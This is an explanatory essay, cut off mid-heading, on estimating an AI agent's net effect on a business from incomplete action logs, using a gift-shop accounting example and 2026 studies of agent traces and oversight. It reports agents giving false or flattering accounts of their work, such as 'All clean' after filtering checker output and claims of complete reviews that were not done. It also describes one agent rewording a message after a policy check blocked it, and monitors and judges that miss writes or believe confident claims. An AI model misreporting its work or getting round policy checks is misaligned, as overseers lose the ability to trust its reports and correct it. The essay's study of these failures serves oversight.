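# Reconstructing an autonomous agent's net effect from incomplete action records

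## What a list of actions leaves out

An AI agent is a software system that takes actions, such as buying, selling, running commands or changing files, with little step-by-step human direction. Fields define the term differently, so *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, used working criteria. A system qualified if it could make consequential decisions with minimal oversight, pursue a broad objective such as "make money" through smaller steps, adapt to vague instructions, and make changes on a computer with tools it chooses, rather than only talk to its user as a chatbot does.

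An agent with write access can change what its owner owns, so those changes have to be tracked. Agents already "delete files, send messages, issue payments" (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, *Auditable Agents*, 2026). The trade outlet PYMNTS reported that an agent can now fill a grocery cart and pay for it (*Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers*, 2026), and that retailers' agents have moved from recommending products to managing inventory (*AI Agents Get to Work in Retail*, 2026).

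An action record is any stored list of what an agent did, whether kept by the agent, its software, or an outside party such as a bank. The most detailed kind is the trace, a step-by-step record of a run that includes messages, calls to other software tools, and the results those tools returned. An overseer, such as the owner or an auditor, usually has some such list but wants to know what the business gained, lost or used up as a result, and what it still owes.

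Adding up the actions on a list often gives the wrong net effect, partly because software records have gaps. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a log shows that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the reply. A log entry may also record a request that never took effect. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a test suite for agents, reproduces this problem with a hidden variable that determines whether an operation went through, while the agent sees only what its tools return. Even a flawless list of actions would not be enough, because much of what happens to a business is not an action of the agent.

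### Stocks, flows and double entry

Accountants and economic statisticians distinguish stocks from flows. A stock is an amount at a given moment, such as $1,000 in the bank on Monday morning or 60 candles on a shelf. A flow is a change over a period, such as $40 spent during the week. An action record lists flows, but only some of them.

In the UN Statistics Division's *Flows, stocks and accounting rules*, a draft chapter of the 2025 manual for national accounts, the flows must capture every change in value between one balance sheet and the next. That requirement forces the statisticians to recognize two sorts of flow. Transactions are mostly dealings between parties by mutual agreement. "Other flows" change the value of assets and debts without any transaction, as a flood or a fall in prices does. A course by van de Ven (2022) gives the resulting identity in one line:

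*change in a stock = transactions + holding gains or losses + other changes in volume*

A holding gain or loss is a change in the price of something the owner kept. A payment log covers part of the first term and none of the other two.

The IFRS Foundation's *Conceptual Framework*, the document behind the international accounting standards, defines an asset as a present economic resource that an entity controls as a result of past events. It defines a liability, or debt, as a present obligation to transfer an economic resource. Equity, or net worth, is what remains after subtracting debts from assets. Assets and debts can arise without any money moving. A business can receive an asset free of charge, and it can owe for work that a supplier finished last week. An intention to pay does not create a debt, so an agent's note that it will order more candles on Friday adds nothing to what the shop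 owes today.

Bookkeepers keep these things consistent through double entry, which records each event twice, once for each side of it. When a shop pays $600 for candles, its cash falls by $600, its stock of candles rises by $600, and its net worth doesn't change. When the shop receives a bill for a service it has already used up, its debts rise and its net worth falls by the same amount. National accountants make two entries for each party to a transaction, so the supplier's books should show the same sale, and an overseer can check the shop's books against them.

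Double-entry bookkeeping catches one-sided mistakes. If someone records $600 leaving the bank and nothing else, the books won't balance until someone also records what the money bought. But the method doesn't catch an event that nobody entered, because both sides are missing and the books still balance.

### Defining the net effect

The quantity the overseer wants is the net effect: the change in everything owned and owed inside a stated boundary over a period, after removing what the owner put in or took out. The boundary is the statement of whose assets, debts and losses count. The opening position is the full list of assets and debts at the start of the period, and the closing position is the same list at the end. With each position reduced to a single figure, assets minus debts,

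*net effect = closing position − opening position − what the owner put in + what the owner took out*

The last two terms keep the owner's deposits and withdrawals from being counted as the agent's results. Suppose a shop owner adds $300 halfway through the month and withdraws $100 near the end. These transfers raise the closing position by $200, but the agent didn't cause that increase. The IFRS Foundation defines profit similarly, as the amount by which closing net assets exceed opening net assets, excluding contributions from owners and distributions to them.

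The formula contains no actions. Given two accurate lists and the owner's own receipts, an overseer could in principle compute the net effect without reading any of the agent's record. But the result would come without an explanation, and accurate lists are hard to get.

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) used much the same idea to test software agents in *Agent-Diff*. They gave agents 224 office tasks in replicas of services such as Slack and Google Calendar, and copied the database tables before and after each run. They scored which entries the run had added, deleted or modified, and ignored the list of calls. Any change the task did not call for counted as a side effect and failed the run, except in fields they had chosen to ignore, such as timestamps. This method has the advantage of not needing prices, but without a common unit like a shop's money, nobody can weigh a wrongly deleted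 file against a correctly booked meeting and get a total.

### A gift shop with four answers

An agent starts a gift shop with $1,000 of its owner's money. It pays $600 for 60 candles and $40 for packaging. It assembles 20 gift baskets, each from two candles and $2 of packaging, and sells 15 of them for $525 in all. Five of the loose candles break. The shop has also run an advertising campaign but has not yet paid the $200 bill. The owner neither adds nor withdraws anything during this period.

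A candle costs $10, so a basket costs $22. Here is every event, with both of its sides and the goods at cost:

| Event | Cash | Goods at cost | Debt | Assets minus debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening position | $1,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Buys 60 candles | −$600 | +$600 | | $0 |
| Buys packaging | −$40 | +$40 | | $0 |
| Assembles 20 baskets | | −$440, +$440 | | $0 |
| Sells 15 baskets | +$525 | −$330 | | +$195 |
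| Five candles break | | −$50 | | −$50 |
| Advertising runs, unpaid | | | +$200 | −$200 |
| Closing position | $885 | $260 | $200 | $945 |

Three of the six events move no cash, so a payment log misses them. It records $600 out, $40 out and $525 in, which gives the first answer, minus $115. This is the correct change in the bank balance, which went from $1,000 to $885, but using it as the change in the shop's value would treat every unsold candle as worthless.

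A bookkeeper would add back the goods that should still be on the shelf. Forty of the 60 candles went into baskets, which leaves 20 loose ones at $10 each, or $200. Five baskets remain at $22 each, or $110. Adding this $310 of goods to minus $115 gives plus $195. The sales give the same figure, since the 15 baskets sold brought in $525 and cost $330 to make. The $22 follows the IFRS Foundation's *International Accounting Standard 2 Inventories*, which includes both the purchase price and the cost of converting materials into a product. (The standard would also include direct labor, but the example assumes that assembly cost nothing beyond the parts.) Assembly is a conversion, an action that turns one asset into another without a sale, and it doesn't change the total when goods are valued at cost.

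The $195 figure is wrong even though the books balance, because they omit two events. The broken candles cost $50, and the inventory standard treats such a loss as an expense of the period in which it happens. The $200 spent on advertising also counts as an expense, even though the campaign may bring in customers next month. The IFRS Foundation's framework treats spending as evidence that a business sought a future benefit, but not as conclusive proof that it obtained an asset, and the inventory standard excludes selling costs from the value of goods. Subtracting both amounts from $195 gives a loss of $55, which matches the change in the shop's position from $1,000 at the start to $945 at the close.

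The fourth answer involves no further event. Suppose the candles and baskets were suited to a holiday that is now over, and what remains will sell for only half its cost. The value of the goods falls from $260 to $130, the closing position becomes $815, and the net effect becomes minus $185. The inventory standard requires this reduction when the evidence supports it. Under the standard, a business must record its goods at the lower of their cost and their net realizable value, which is the expected selling price minus the costs of finishing and selling them.

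An overseer who read only the payment log would have arrived, by luck, at a figure between the last two answers. If the shop had bought 30 more candles on the final day, that figure would have been minus $415, while the other three would have changed only if the extra candles lost value.

### Why valuation can change the sign

Once the cash and the debt are certain, the shop's net effect depends only on the value of its goods. The shop holds $885 and owes $200, so it needs goods worth $315 to get back to its starting $1,000, and its net effect is the value of the goods minus $315. At cost, the goods are worth $260, so the shop has lost $55. If the overseer values the five remaining baskets at the $35 each that the other 15 fetched, and leaves the 15 surviving candles at cost, the goods are worth $325 and the shop has made $10.

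Under the inventory standard, a gift shop cannot count that gain before a sale, although commodity broker-traders can carry their goods at market value less selling costs. The framework's definition of prudence rules out understating assets as well as overstating them, so the lowest figure is not automatically the safest one to report. Fifteen recent sales at $35 are good evidence against halving the value of a $22 basket, and an overseer who prefers minus $185 should have a reason, such as the end of the season. The choice also shifts results between periods. If the shop writes its goods down by $130 and demand recovers while they are still on the shelf, the standard requires the shop to reverse the write-down, up to the original amount. The next period's accounts would then show a gain that the agent did nothing to produce.

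The result can also depend on the unit of measurement. The framework allows a business to measure its capital either in plain money or in purchasing power. If prices in general rose by 2% over the period, the owner would need $1,020 at the end to be as well off as before, and the result would change from minus $55 to minus $75.

### Where the boundary falls

The shop's $1,000 belongs to its owner, and the agent only handles it. Under an accounting rule written with human and corporate agents in mind, goods that an agent holds but the principal controls are not the agent's assets. The example therefore draws the accounting boundary around the shop. The framework permits this even when the shop is only part of a company and not a legal entity, provided that the set of activities inside the boundary is not arbitrary or incomplete and that the accounts describe how the boundary was chosen.

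The net effect depends on what the boundary includes. If the owner also owns the advertising firm and the boundary includes both businesses, the $200 that the shop owes cancels against the $200 that the firm expects to receive. The combined result is plus $145, less whatever the firm spent on running the campaign. If the owner pays for the agent's computing from a separate account, the minus $55 omits that cost, which an owner deciding whether to keep the agent would want to include. The figure also omits harm to outsiders. A customer who finds a cracked candle in a basket has suffered a loss, but it does not affect the shop's position until the shop owes a refund.

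The net effect is minus $55 for the shop alone, with goods valued at cost. The number means little if an overseer quotes it without those conditions. It also doesn't show how much of the loss the agent caused, since candles can break in any shop.

### What the net effect does not tell

The net effect is a poor measure of how much an agent did. The shop's cash movements add up to $1,165, over 20 times the size of the loss, and an agent that bought and returned the same candles all week could produce a very long log with no net change. Conversely, a single software command can empty a directory. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) explains that several benchmarks check the final database because many different sequences of calls can satisfy the same request. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) points out that such a check doesn't measure efficiency or the quality of the interaction.

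Whether the agent had permission to act is a separate question from what effect it had. If the owner had capped advertising at $100, the campaign would have broken that rule even if it had doubled sales, while the agent broke no rule when its candles fell off a shelf. The two questions also need different evidence. Nian and colleagues study rules that a machine can check, such as a requirement that a user approve a certain tool beforehand, and they allow three verdicts: the agent complied, it violated the rule, or the record is not enough to decide. If a record has no field for approvals, it can't settle whether the agent followed the approval rule, however many events it holds, though it might still be good enough for counting candles.

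A list of actions also leaves out intention. The shop is down $55 whether the agent ordered the advertising as part of a plan, misread a price or repeated an order by mistake, and an overseer cannot tell which of these happened from the loss alone. It is unclear how far the word "intention" applies to agents, though an overseer can count the candles without settling that. Staufer and colleagues use verbs such as "pursue" and "choose" for agents only as shorthand for computational processes, without attributing humanlike intentions to them.

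## What agent traces record and what they miss

Suppose the gift shop's agent orders its 60 candles online. The language model inside the agent writes a request that names a tool and specifies the product, quantity and price. The harness, the ordinary software that runs the model, turns this text into a message and sends it to the supplier. The supplier's system creates the order or refuses to, then replies. The harness shows the model some or all of the reply and saves some or all of the exchange in the trace. The trace therefore contains only messages about the order, which itself exists only in the supplier's system, and differences between the two can arise at each step.

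### From request to stored record

A request can fail before it leaves the harness. Varun (2026), in *Before the First Edit*, examined public traces of the coding agent Pi. In 136 runs, Pi changed an existing Python file without triggering a safeguard meant to step in before its first edit. In 128 of those runs, Pi had asked the editing tool to change such a file and received an error, nearly always because it had supplied plain text where the tool expected a structured object. Counting these requests as edits would include changes that never happened, although the files did change later by another route.

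A harness may also block a request or hold it for a person's approval. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites the message and sends it after a human approves. A trace that keeps only the last step gives the right number of emails sent, which is enough to work out the net effect. But an auditor couldn't tell from it whether the agent had reworded the message to get around the policy.

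After an agent sends a request, the reply may not show what the outside system did. *AGIBenchmark* creates this situation on purpose. If the candle order gets an unclear reply, the shop has spent either $600 or nothing. If the agent tries again and gets the same reply, the shop has spent $0, $600 or $1,200, and the trace is identical in all three cases. Error codes aren't reliable evidence either. In tests that Varun constructed, one command exited with an error after changing a file, while others reported success but changed nothing.

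An accurate reply can also lose its meaning when the agent shortens it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations between developers and coding agents in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. In one, the agent ran a code checker but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". This left a line stating that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error, and the tool can print the same line alongside error messages. In another, an agent announced that its fix was "deployed and healthy" because a health check had passed, but the check had tested an older version of the program.

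More information is lost in storage, as with the database log that lacked both query and reply. Delegation causes another kind of loss. Agents often hand part of a job to subagents, which are further model sessions working under the first. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, found that agent products store subagents' activity in different ways, so they had to gather separate session records to tell which files a run had read. Claude Sonnet 5 delegated in 61 of 100 runs when it was free to choose, so this complication was not rare. Conversely, a log may record a subagent's call to an outside service but not which agent started the task.

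When an agent keeps information from one session to the next, a partly completed purchase has to stay traceable to the stored information that authorized it (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, *Always-On Agents*, 2026). That authorization may date from an earlier session, so the trace of the purchase alone might not include it.

### File changes without a logged write

When a coding agent uses a dedicated editing tool, the log usually has an entry that names the file. But many agents can also change files by running shell commands. A command can copy another file over the original, or run a script that determines the file's name only as it runs. The log then contains the text of the command but no entry for the write.

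In the Pi traces, Varun found 90 runs in which a failed edit came before a shell command that appeared to write to the same file. Varun could confirm a change in only seven of them, where the agent happened to run the same read command just before and just after the apparent write, and the output differed. The traces of the other 83 runs don't contain enough information to tell whether the shell command changed the file.

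Searching an agent's commands for telltale words is a poor way to detect writes. SI2CA, a system that adjusts its behavior based on how many write commands an agent has issued, recognizes them from a fixed list of text fragments. The list includes "python -c" but not the common variant "python3 -c". Varun found ten "python3 -c" commands that came between two reads of a file with different results. None of the ten increased the count.

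Varun then built a test with known answers, running 13 actions in each of three code repositories. Of the 39 actions, 24 changed a source file. A rule that checked only the editing tool caught three of them. Of the 30 shell commands, 21 changed a file. The SI2CA list caught six of those and wrongly flagged three of the other nine. Varun deliberately picked awkward commands, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary work. In all 51 of Varun's live runs in which a small local model changed a Python file, the first change came through the editing tool.

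### Measuring the gaps

Nian and colleagues propose four measures of how much a record contains. Two concern single actions. They start from a list of relevant actions, such as payments, file operations and approvals, and a list of the fields needed to reconstruct each one:

*action coverage = relevant actions with at least one recorded field ÷ all relevant actions*

*record fidelity = the average, over the covered actions, of (needed fields recorded ÷ needed fields)*

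Suppose the shop's agent makes three purchases and places one advertising order. Reconstructing each action takes four fields: item, quantity, price and result. The log has an entry for each purchase but none for the advertising order, so action coverage is 3/4. The three entries contain four, two and three of the needed fields, so record fidelity is the average of 1, 0.5 and 0.75, which is 0.75.

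The average leaves out the advertising order because fidelity covers only logged actions. Coverage gives every action equal weight, so it would still be 3/4 if the missing entry were a $5 box of labels instead of a $200 debt. Someone who cares about the net effect would want to weight actions by value, but the value of an unrecorded action is usually unknown.

The other two measures concern the phases of a run, such as planning, waiting for approval, or retrying. Nian and colleagues divide a run into segments, each an unbroken series of steps in the same phase. They count a segment as observed if the record is good enough to infer both that it happened and which phase it was:

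*lifecycle coverage = observed segments ÷ all segments*

*gap burden = total length of the unobserved segments, in steps or in time*

The two can come apart. With lifecycle coverage of 0.9, they note, a record might lack a single step or a thousand.

The denominators of action coverage and lifecycle coverage include things the log may have missed, so an auditor can't calculate either measure from the log alone. The auditor also needs another source or an estimate of how many events are missing. Nian and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. Without explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, a log with no approval phase looks the same whether nobody gave approval or nobody recorded it.

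### When one missing field is decisive

A record with no approval field can't show whether an agent followed a rule that requires approval. Nian and colleagues prove the general case: a record can yield a verdict on a rule only if the fields recorded across the relevant steps include every field the rule requires. Logging more events in the same format doesn't help, because they all lack the same field.

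The paper describes this as "not a deep result", and it is close to true by definition. The hard part is working out which fields a rule requires, since that can depend on the case. Suppose the shop's owner requires approval only for advertising that costs more than $100. An auditor can clear an $80 campaign without an approval field, but needs one for the $200 campaign.

The same reasoning applies to amounts. Ten thousand purchase entries without quantities don't show how many candles the shop bought, unless the number can be calculated from the payments and a known price. An auditor might also find the quantities on the supplier's invoices. The proposition covers only what can be determined from one record, so a second source can still answer a question that the first leaves open.

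### Three experiments on recording and recovery

*Auditable Agents* also reports three experiments, all using tools its authors developed. The first examines how well existing agent software is built. A scanner that inspects code without running it produced 617 security findings across six open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, and rated 269 of them critical. Nearly two thirds (64%) involved tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

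Nian and colleagues treat these security flaws as indirect evidence of gaps in records, arguing that a system with unchecked tool inputs can't produce trustworthy records of its actions. That is plausible, but a tool can be insecure and still log everything it does. The count also needs some caution, because only 134 of the 617 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When the team ran a later version of the scanner on another project, OpenClaw, automatic sorting classed 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false alarms, mostly because they reflected deliberate design choices.

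Aegis is a program that intercepts each of an agent's tool calls before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It saves the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision in records designed to expose later tampering. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds and 99% of delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds, which is short compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set, with a false alarm rate of 1.2% on 500 harmless calls.

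Speed is therefore a weak reason to leave out arguments and results. But the Aegis evaluation did not measure what share of an agent's actions would reach Aegis in normal use, and Aegis captures only part of the chain of delegation. Because it sits on the agent's side, it can save the supplier's reply to the candle order but not a record of what the supplier later shipped.

The remaining experiment tested what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. The method, implicit execution tracing, uses a secret key to bias each agent's choice of words, which leaves a statistical pattern in the text. In tests on teams of four to six agents, the key made it possible to attribute 82% to 87% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the final text to the right agent. The order of the recovered passages was also close to the true one, with a similarity score of 0.91 to 0.95. In a test that removed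 all agent identifiers, attribution at the level of whole agents was only 21.5% to 24.5%, though the comparison methods reached at most 4.2%.

The method did not recover which agents had communicated with each other, whether anyone had broken a rule, or any field that left no trace in the text. For the shop, it might identify which agent wrote "I ordered the candles", but not whether the order went through. It also works only if someone has built the signal into the agents beforehand.

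### Comparing the system before and after

An overseer can avoid many of these gaps by comparing the system itself before and after a run, as *Agent-Diff* did with database tables. Files are commonly compared by hashing, which computes a short fingerprint from a file's contents. In practice, the fingerprint changes whenever the contents do. Varun hashed every ordinary Python file before and after each action, and the results matched a direct comparison of the files' bytes in all 39 constructed cases, including those where the error code or the wording of the command was misleading.

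Hashing after every action shows which action came just before a change. Comparing only the start and end of a run takes less computation, but it misses anything the agent did and later reversed. This is often harmless, because editing a file and then restoring it has no net effect on the owner. But undoing an action can cost money. If the shop's agent orders candles and then cancels for a $30 fee, the list of open orders is unchanged but the bank balance is $30 lower. The comparison shows the fee only if it includes the bank account.

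Even with a check after every action, Varun's method misses writes that the same action undoes, symbolic links (files that point to other files), source code in other languages, and changes outside the watched folder. It can also attribute a change to the agent when another program made it at the same time.

Effects on outside systems are a bigger problem for an overseer who can copy only the agent's own files. In one conversation that Yang and colleagues studied, the agent had to update a pull request, which is a proposal to merge changes into a project. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded to the main repository, while the pull request drew on a contributor's separate copy. Comparing the local files would have confirmed that the agent had done the work. The failure was visible only on the pull request, which still showed conflicts.

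A list of changes also does not show how good the changes are. In Varun's last set of runs, 15 ended with altered Python files, and only seven of those passed the tests Varun could run. One agent replaced a 662-line file with eight lines that still passed a syntax check.

Automatic checks of the final state can also be wrong. *OSWorld-Verified*, a test suite of desktop computer tasks, checks each result with a script. For *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators reviewed every run the scripts had passed and found none that should have failed. Among the rejected runs, however, one annotator found 37 valid results and the other found 35, and they agreed on 34. In one case, the agent had added a column at position D of a spreadsheet, but the script looked only at column C. When a study uses such scripts to evaluate an agent or a judge, some of the apparent errors may be errors in the scripts.

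### Agents' reports against outcomes

An overseer in a hurry may read only the agent's final report. Several studies from 2026 measured how often such reports are wrong, using different standards. Some compared the report with the state of the system afterwards.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' claims with what had happened in two collections of runs. One covered customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, where an agent might say it had issued a refund that wasn't in the database. The other, AppWorld, covered personal tasks such as payments and email, where an agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database when it finishes. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tested agents that control robots and compared their claims with an automatic verifier's results. In part of *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents had to modify another agent, and the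 evaluators checked the modified agent's claims against logs of its effects, stored data and output files.

Other studies compared the report with the agent's own trace. Smyth and colleagues asked 12 models to review collections of files, then checked whether the model in each run had read at least one distinctive line from every file. Yang and colleagues sampled 435 reports from real programming work and looked for claims that the earlier records contradicted or did not support.

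| Study | Report compared with | How often the report was wrong or misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Advani, airline and shop | Database | 45% to 48% of failed runs |
| Advani, telecom | Database | 3% of failed runs |
| Advani, AppWorld | Database | 75.8% of failed runs with an explicit claim |
| *CodeActionBench* | Verifier | 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of failed attempts, for three models |
| *AgentSWE* | Effect logs, stored data and files | 13 of 33 runs |
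| Smyth and colleagues | Trace | 80.4% of incomplete reviews |
| Yang and colleagues | Trace | 37.2% of all reports |

The percentages are not comparable, because most of them leave out the runs that went well. Advani's customer service agents usually succeeded, and their 616 false claims of success amount to about 6% of all 9,876 runs. The AppWorld figure comes from much older models, such as GPT-4o, and leaves out two agent designs that wrote "success" every time they finished. In the tests by Smyth and colleagues, 67.9% of the reviews were incomplete, so more than half of all runs ended in a misleading report. But the researchers had designed the tasks to demand thorough reading, and they counted a report as misleading if it failed to mention a gap. The figure from Yang and colleagues is probably the best guide to everyday programming, though they counted a report as unfaithful even if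 it contained only one bad claim, as 62 of the 162 unfaithful reports did.

The errors tend to overstate success. *AgentSWE* also examined the final reports of agents that had built or improved other agents, and found nine that the record contradicted. All nine claimed completion, while none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion was contradicted. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an overseer can trust an admission of failure more than a claim of success.

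An agent's false claim of a complete review can hide defects it missed. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files, and agents reported 83.2% of them when they had read all the relevant lines, compared with 1.8% when they hadn't. In runs where the agent falsely claimed a complete review, it missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% in runs where it had at least opened every file.

The low telecom figure may be a clue to a remedy. In that setting, a simulated customer could check the system's state independently, whereas in the other two only the agent had access. Advani does not claim that this caused the difference, since there was only one such setting and it yielded just 15 false claims.

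### Judges that read the trace

Reading traces by hand is slow, so developers often give the job to another language model, known as a judge. Advani tested five judge models with five different prompts and scored them by AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best result was 0.64. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as proof of success, and giving them the full task specification did not help. On AppWorld, where they were given only the sequence of calls and had to separate false successes from admitted failures, the best score was 0.54.

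A simple classifier based on word frequencies did better on the customer service runs, scoring 0.83. When it flagged the tenth of runs it rated most suspicious, it caught 72% of the false successes, but half of its flags were false alarms. The judges were much weaker than the strongest models available in late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' verdicts on web tasks with human labels. Among existing judges, WebVoyager accepted at least 45% of failed runs and WebJudge at least 22%. The paper also cites *AgentRewardBench*, a 2025 study of 1,302 expert-labeled runs in which no judge exceeded 70% precision, meaning that at least 30% of the runs each judge passed had failed. The paper's own verifier brought false acceptances close to zero. It breaks a task into separate criteria, finds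 the most relevant screenshots for each one, and gives the screenshots priority over the agent's claims.

*CUA-Universe* (2026) reports an even better judge. Human annotators classed 475 of the 480 runs it had accepted as full successes and the other five as partial ones. Its overall agreement with the annotators was 97.0%, after adjusting for how often it accepts runs. So judging can be reliable, but the annotators were scoring the same recorded runs. If a recording omits a failed save or a duplicate payment, a human and a model can agree and both be wrong.

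Evaluators can judge the same evidence differently. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), two models from different companies independently labeled 150 runs, and their labels differed on the verdict or its category in 74 of them.

In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of letting a judge also inspect the machine after the run. A screenshot might show edited text, for example, but only the file on disk shows whether the agent saved it. They measured judges against the official state checks of three test suites. A judge that assessed a run in a single pass, without inspecting the machine, accepted between 15.4% and 27.9% of failed runs. A model-written program that queried the machine's state did little better, accepting 16.9% to 25.9%, so access to the state is not enough if the program queries the wrong part of it.

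Sun and colleagues' system, VeriCUA, first explores the application to learn where it keeps its data, then chooses what to inspect. On a suite of Android phone tasks, it accepted 7.7% of failed runs, compared with 15.4% for the single-pass judge. On a suite of desktop tasks, the rates were 13.9% and 27.9%. VeriCUA also gave no verdict on 18% of the phone runs and 22% of the desktop runs. Because Sun and colleagues counted those cases as rejections, some of the improvement may come from withheld verdicts.

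## Actions that create, destroy or convert assets

When an agent buys candles, the supplier also has a record of the sale. No second record exists when the agent assembles a basket or a candle breaks, because nobody outside the shop takes part. An overseer can still track these events by counting each kind of asset in its own physical unit:

*closing quantity = opening quantity + received − given up + created − destroyed*

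"Received" and "given up" cover dealings with other parties, while "created" and "destroyed" cover changes inside the boundary. A conversion appears as the destruction of one asset and the creation of another, so "destroyed" includes ordinary use. For example, when a shop puts loose candles in a gift basket, the candles are intact, but the shop no longer has them as loose candles.

The gift shop's month looks like this:

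| | Opening | Received | Given up | Created | Destroyed | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $1,000 | $525 | $640 | | | $885 |
| Candles | 0 | 60 | | | 45 | 15 |
| Sets of packaging | 0 | 20 | | | 20 | 0 |
| Baskets | 0 | | 15 | 20 | | 5 |
| Debt for advertising | $0 | | | $200 | | $200 |

A payment log gives an overseer only the cash row. If its entries also list items and quantities, the overseer can fill in "received" and "given up" for goods that someone paid for. But the overseer can't fill in "created" or "destroyed" from any payment log, because no money changes hands when a candle goes into a basket or falls off a shelf and breaks.

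Counting the shelf at the end of the month gives the difference between those two columns. For candles, the difference is minus 45, which doesn't show how many the agent used and how many broke. To work that out, the overseer needs to know that each basket takes two candles. Twenty baskets account for 40 candles, and the other five are missing for some other reason.

### Events that no payment marks

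When an agent turns purchased parts into goods such as baskets, a payment log makes the agent's net effect look worse than it was, because the log records what the parts cost but not the goods made from them. If the agent makes something without buying parts, such as a program or a set of product descriptions, the log may not even show a cost.

Consumption causes the opposite error, because anyone who assumes that purchases are still in stock will overstate what remains. The shop paid $40 for packaging and has used all of it. Prepaid services cause the same error on a larger scale. An agent can spend weeks using up $500 of computing credit while the log shows only the owner's original payment.

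A complete trace may help with production and consumption, since the agent probably issued an instruction to assemble the baskets. It won't help with breakage, theft or spoilage, which involve no instruction. For deletion, the trace usually contains the command, but the command may not show how much it removed.

In a payment log, a new debt makes the current period look too good and a later one too bad. The shop's $200 advertising bill will reach the log next month, when a different agent might be in charge. Promises are harder to account for. Suppose the agent accepts an order for 100 baskets at $20 each, when each costs $22 to make. The shop's goods and money are unchanged, but it has committed to losing $200. Accountants generally leave an order off the balance sheet until one side starts to fulfill it, but they make an exception for contracts expected to lose money.

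Some rights expire if nobody uses them, and a list of actions doesn't show this. If a supplier gives the shop a $50 credit that expires on the 31st and the agent doesn't use it, the shop loses an asset. The shop can also gain this way, since it no longer owes the goods when a customer lets a gift voucher expire.

### Why money balances and quantities do not

In a purchase, the price sets the value of the goods equal to the money paid. The quantities also match, since the supplier has 60 fewer candles and the shop has 60 more.

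A conversion has no price and no second party. When 40 candles and 20 sets of packaging become 20 baskets, only the recipe connects those quantities. The books still balance in money because the bookkeeper sets the value of each basket to the total cost of its inputs, $22. That figure doesn't show what anyone would pay for a basket.

Valuing the baskets at their $35 selling price instead would show a gain of $260 on twenty baskets as soon as they were assembled, before any were sold. An owner who rewarded the agent for reported profit would then be rewarding it for making baskets that might not sell. A similar error let a trader at the securities firm Kidder, Peabody report large false profits in the early 1990s, when a system credited profit to the future conversion of one form of bond into another.

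Valuing assets at cost can hide a loss, as with holiday stock that will sell for only half of what it cost. It can also hide waste. Suppose the bookkeeper sees that 45 candles are gone and charges all of them to the 20 baskets. Each basket is then recorded at $24.50, and $12.50 of the $50 breakage is counted in the value of the five unsold baskets.

### McCarthy's resources, events and agents

In a July 1982 paper, William McCarthy, an accounting researcher at Michigan State University, proposed replacing accounts, debits and credits with a database of linked tables. The university's news site, MSUToday (2026), calls the paper the seminal account of the resources-events-agents model, or REA. Resources are things of value, events are changes in them, and "agents" are the people, companies or departments involved.

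*The REA Accounting Model as an Accounting and Economic Ontology* (McCarthy, Geerts and Gal, 2019) illustrates the model with a cookie company. On July 3 the company buys four dozen eggs at $5.15 a dozen. The database links that purchase to the eggs, the supplier, the employee who bought them and the payment of $20.60 two days later. An earlier purchase of eggs and butter cost $48.26, and the company paid $30.00 that morning and $18.26 the next day. Subtracting the linked payments made so far from the purchase gives the debt at any moment, so the overnight debt of $18.26 needs no separate entry.

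The 1982 model had no separate kind of event for conversions. It treated manufacturing as a series of exchanges between departments, so a bakery would be modelled as buying flour from its own storeroom. McCarthy and Guido Geerts began to revise this in 1992 and had given conversions their own form by 2000. In an exchange, the company gives a resource to an outside party and takes another in return. A conversion involves only parties inside the company, and it uses or consumes resources to produce others.

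The quantity balance depends on whether an action consumes an asset or only uses it. Baking consumes flour but only uses the oven. A count shows one oven before and after, so it misses the wear.

Other conversions change an attribute of an object but leave every quantity the same. McCarthy and colleagues give the examples of maintaining an airplane, delivering a product and inspecting a car. A count of cars shows the inspection only if it lists inspected and uninspected cars separately, just as a count of candles shows breakage only if someone checks whether they are broken.

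Production also takes time. In the revised model, a production run is one long event that contains many short ones, such as taking an engine from stock and installing it. If the gift shop's agent stops halfway, the candles have left the shelf but there are no finished baskets. Accountants normally record these unfinished goods as an asset called work in process. Geerts and McCarthy came to see work in process as a feature of an interrupted event. Either way, an overseer who counts only loose candles and finished baskets will find too few of both.

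The model represents promises, called commitments, in a separate layer. A plan to use flour next week can trigger an order for flour today, so commitments run from the product back to the materials, in the opposite direction to goods. Debts have had less attention, and McCarthy and colleagues list the specification of debt and equity claims among the parts that still need work.

A broken candle fits the model poorly because nothing comes in to match what goes out. An overseer could look for such losses by searching the database for outflows with no matching inflow. The search would also return gifts and advance payments, and it would miss any breakage that nobody recorded.

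### Ellerman's vector accounts

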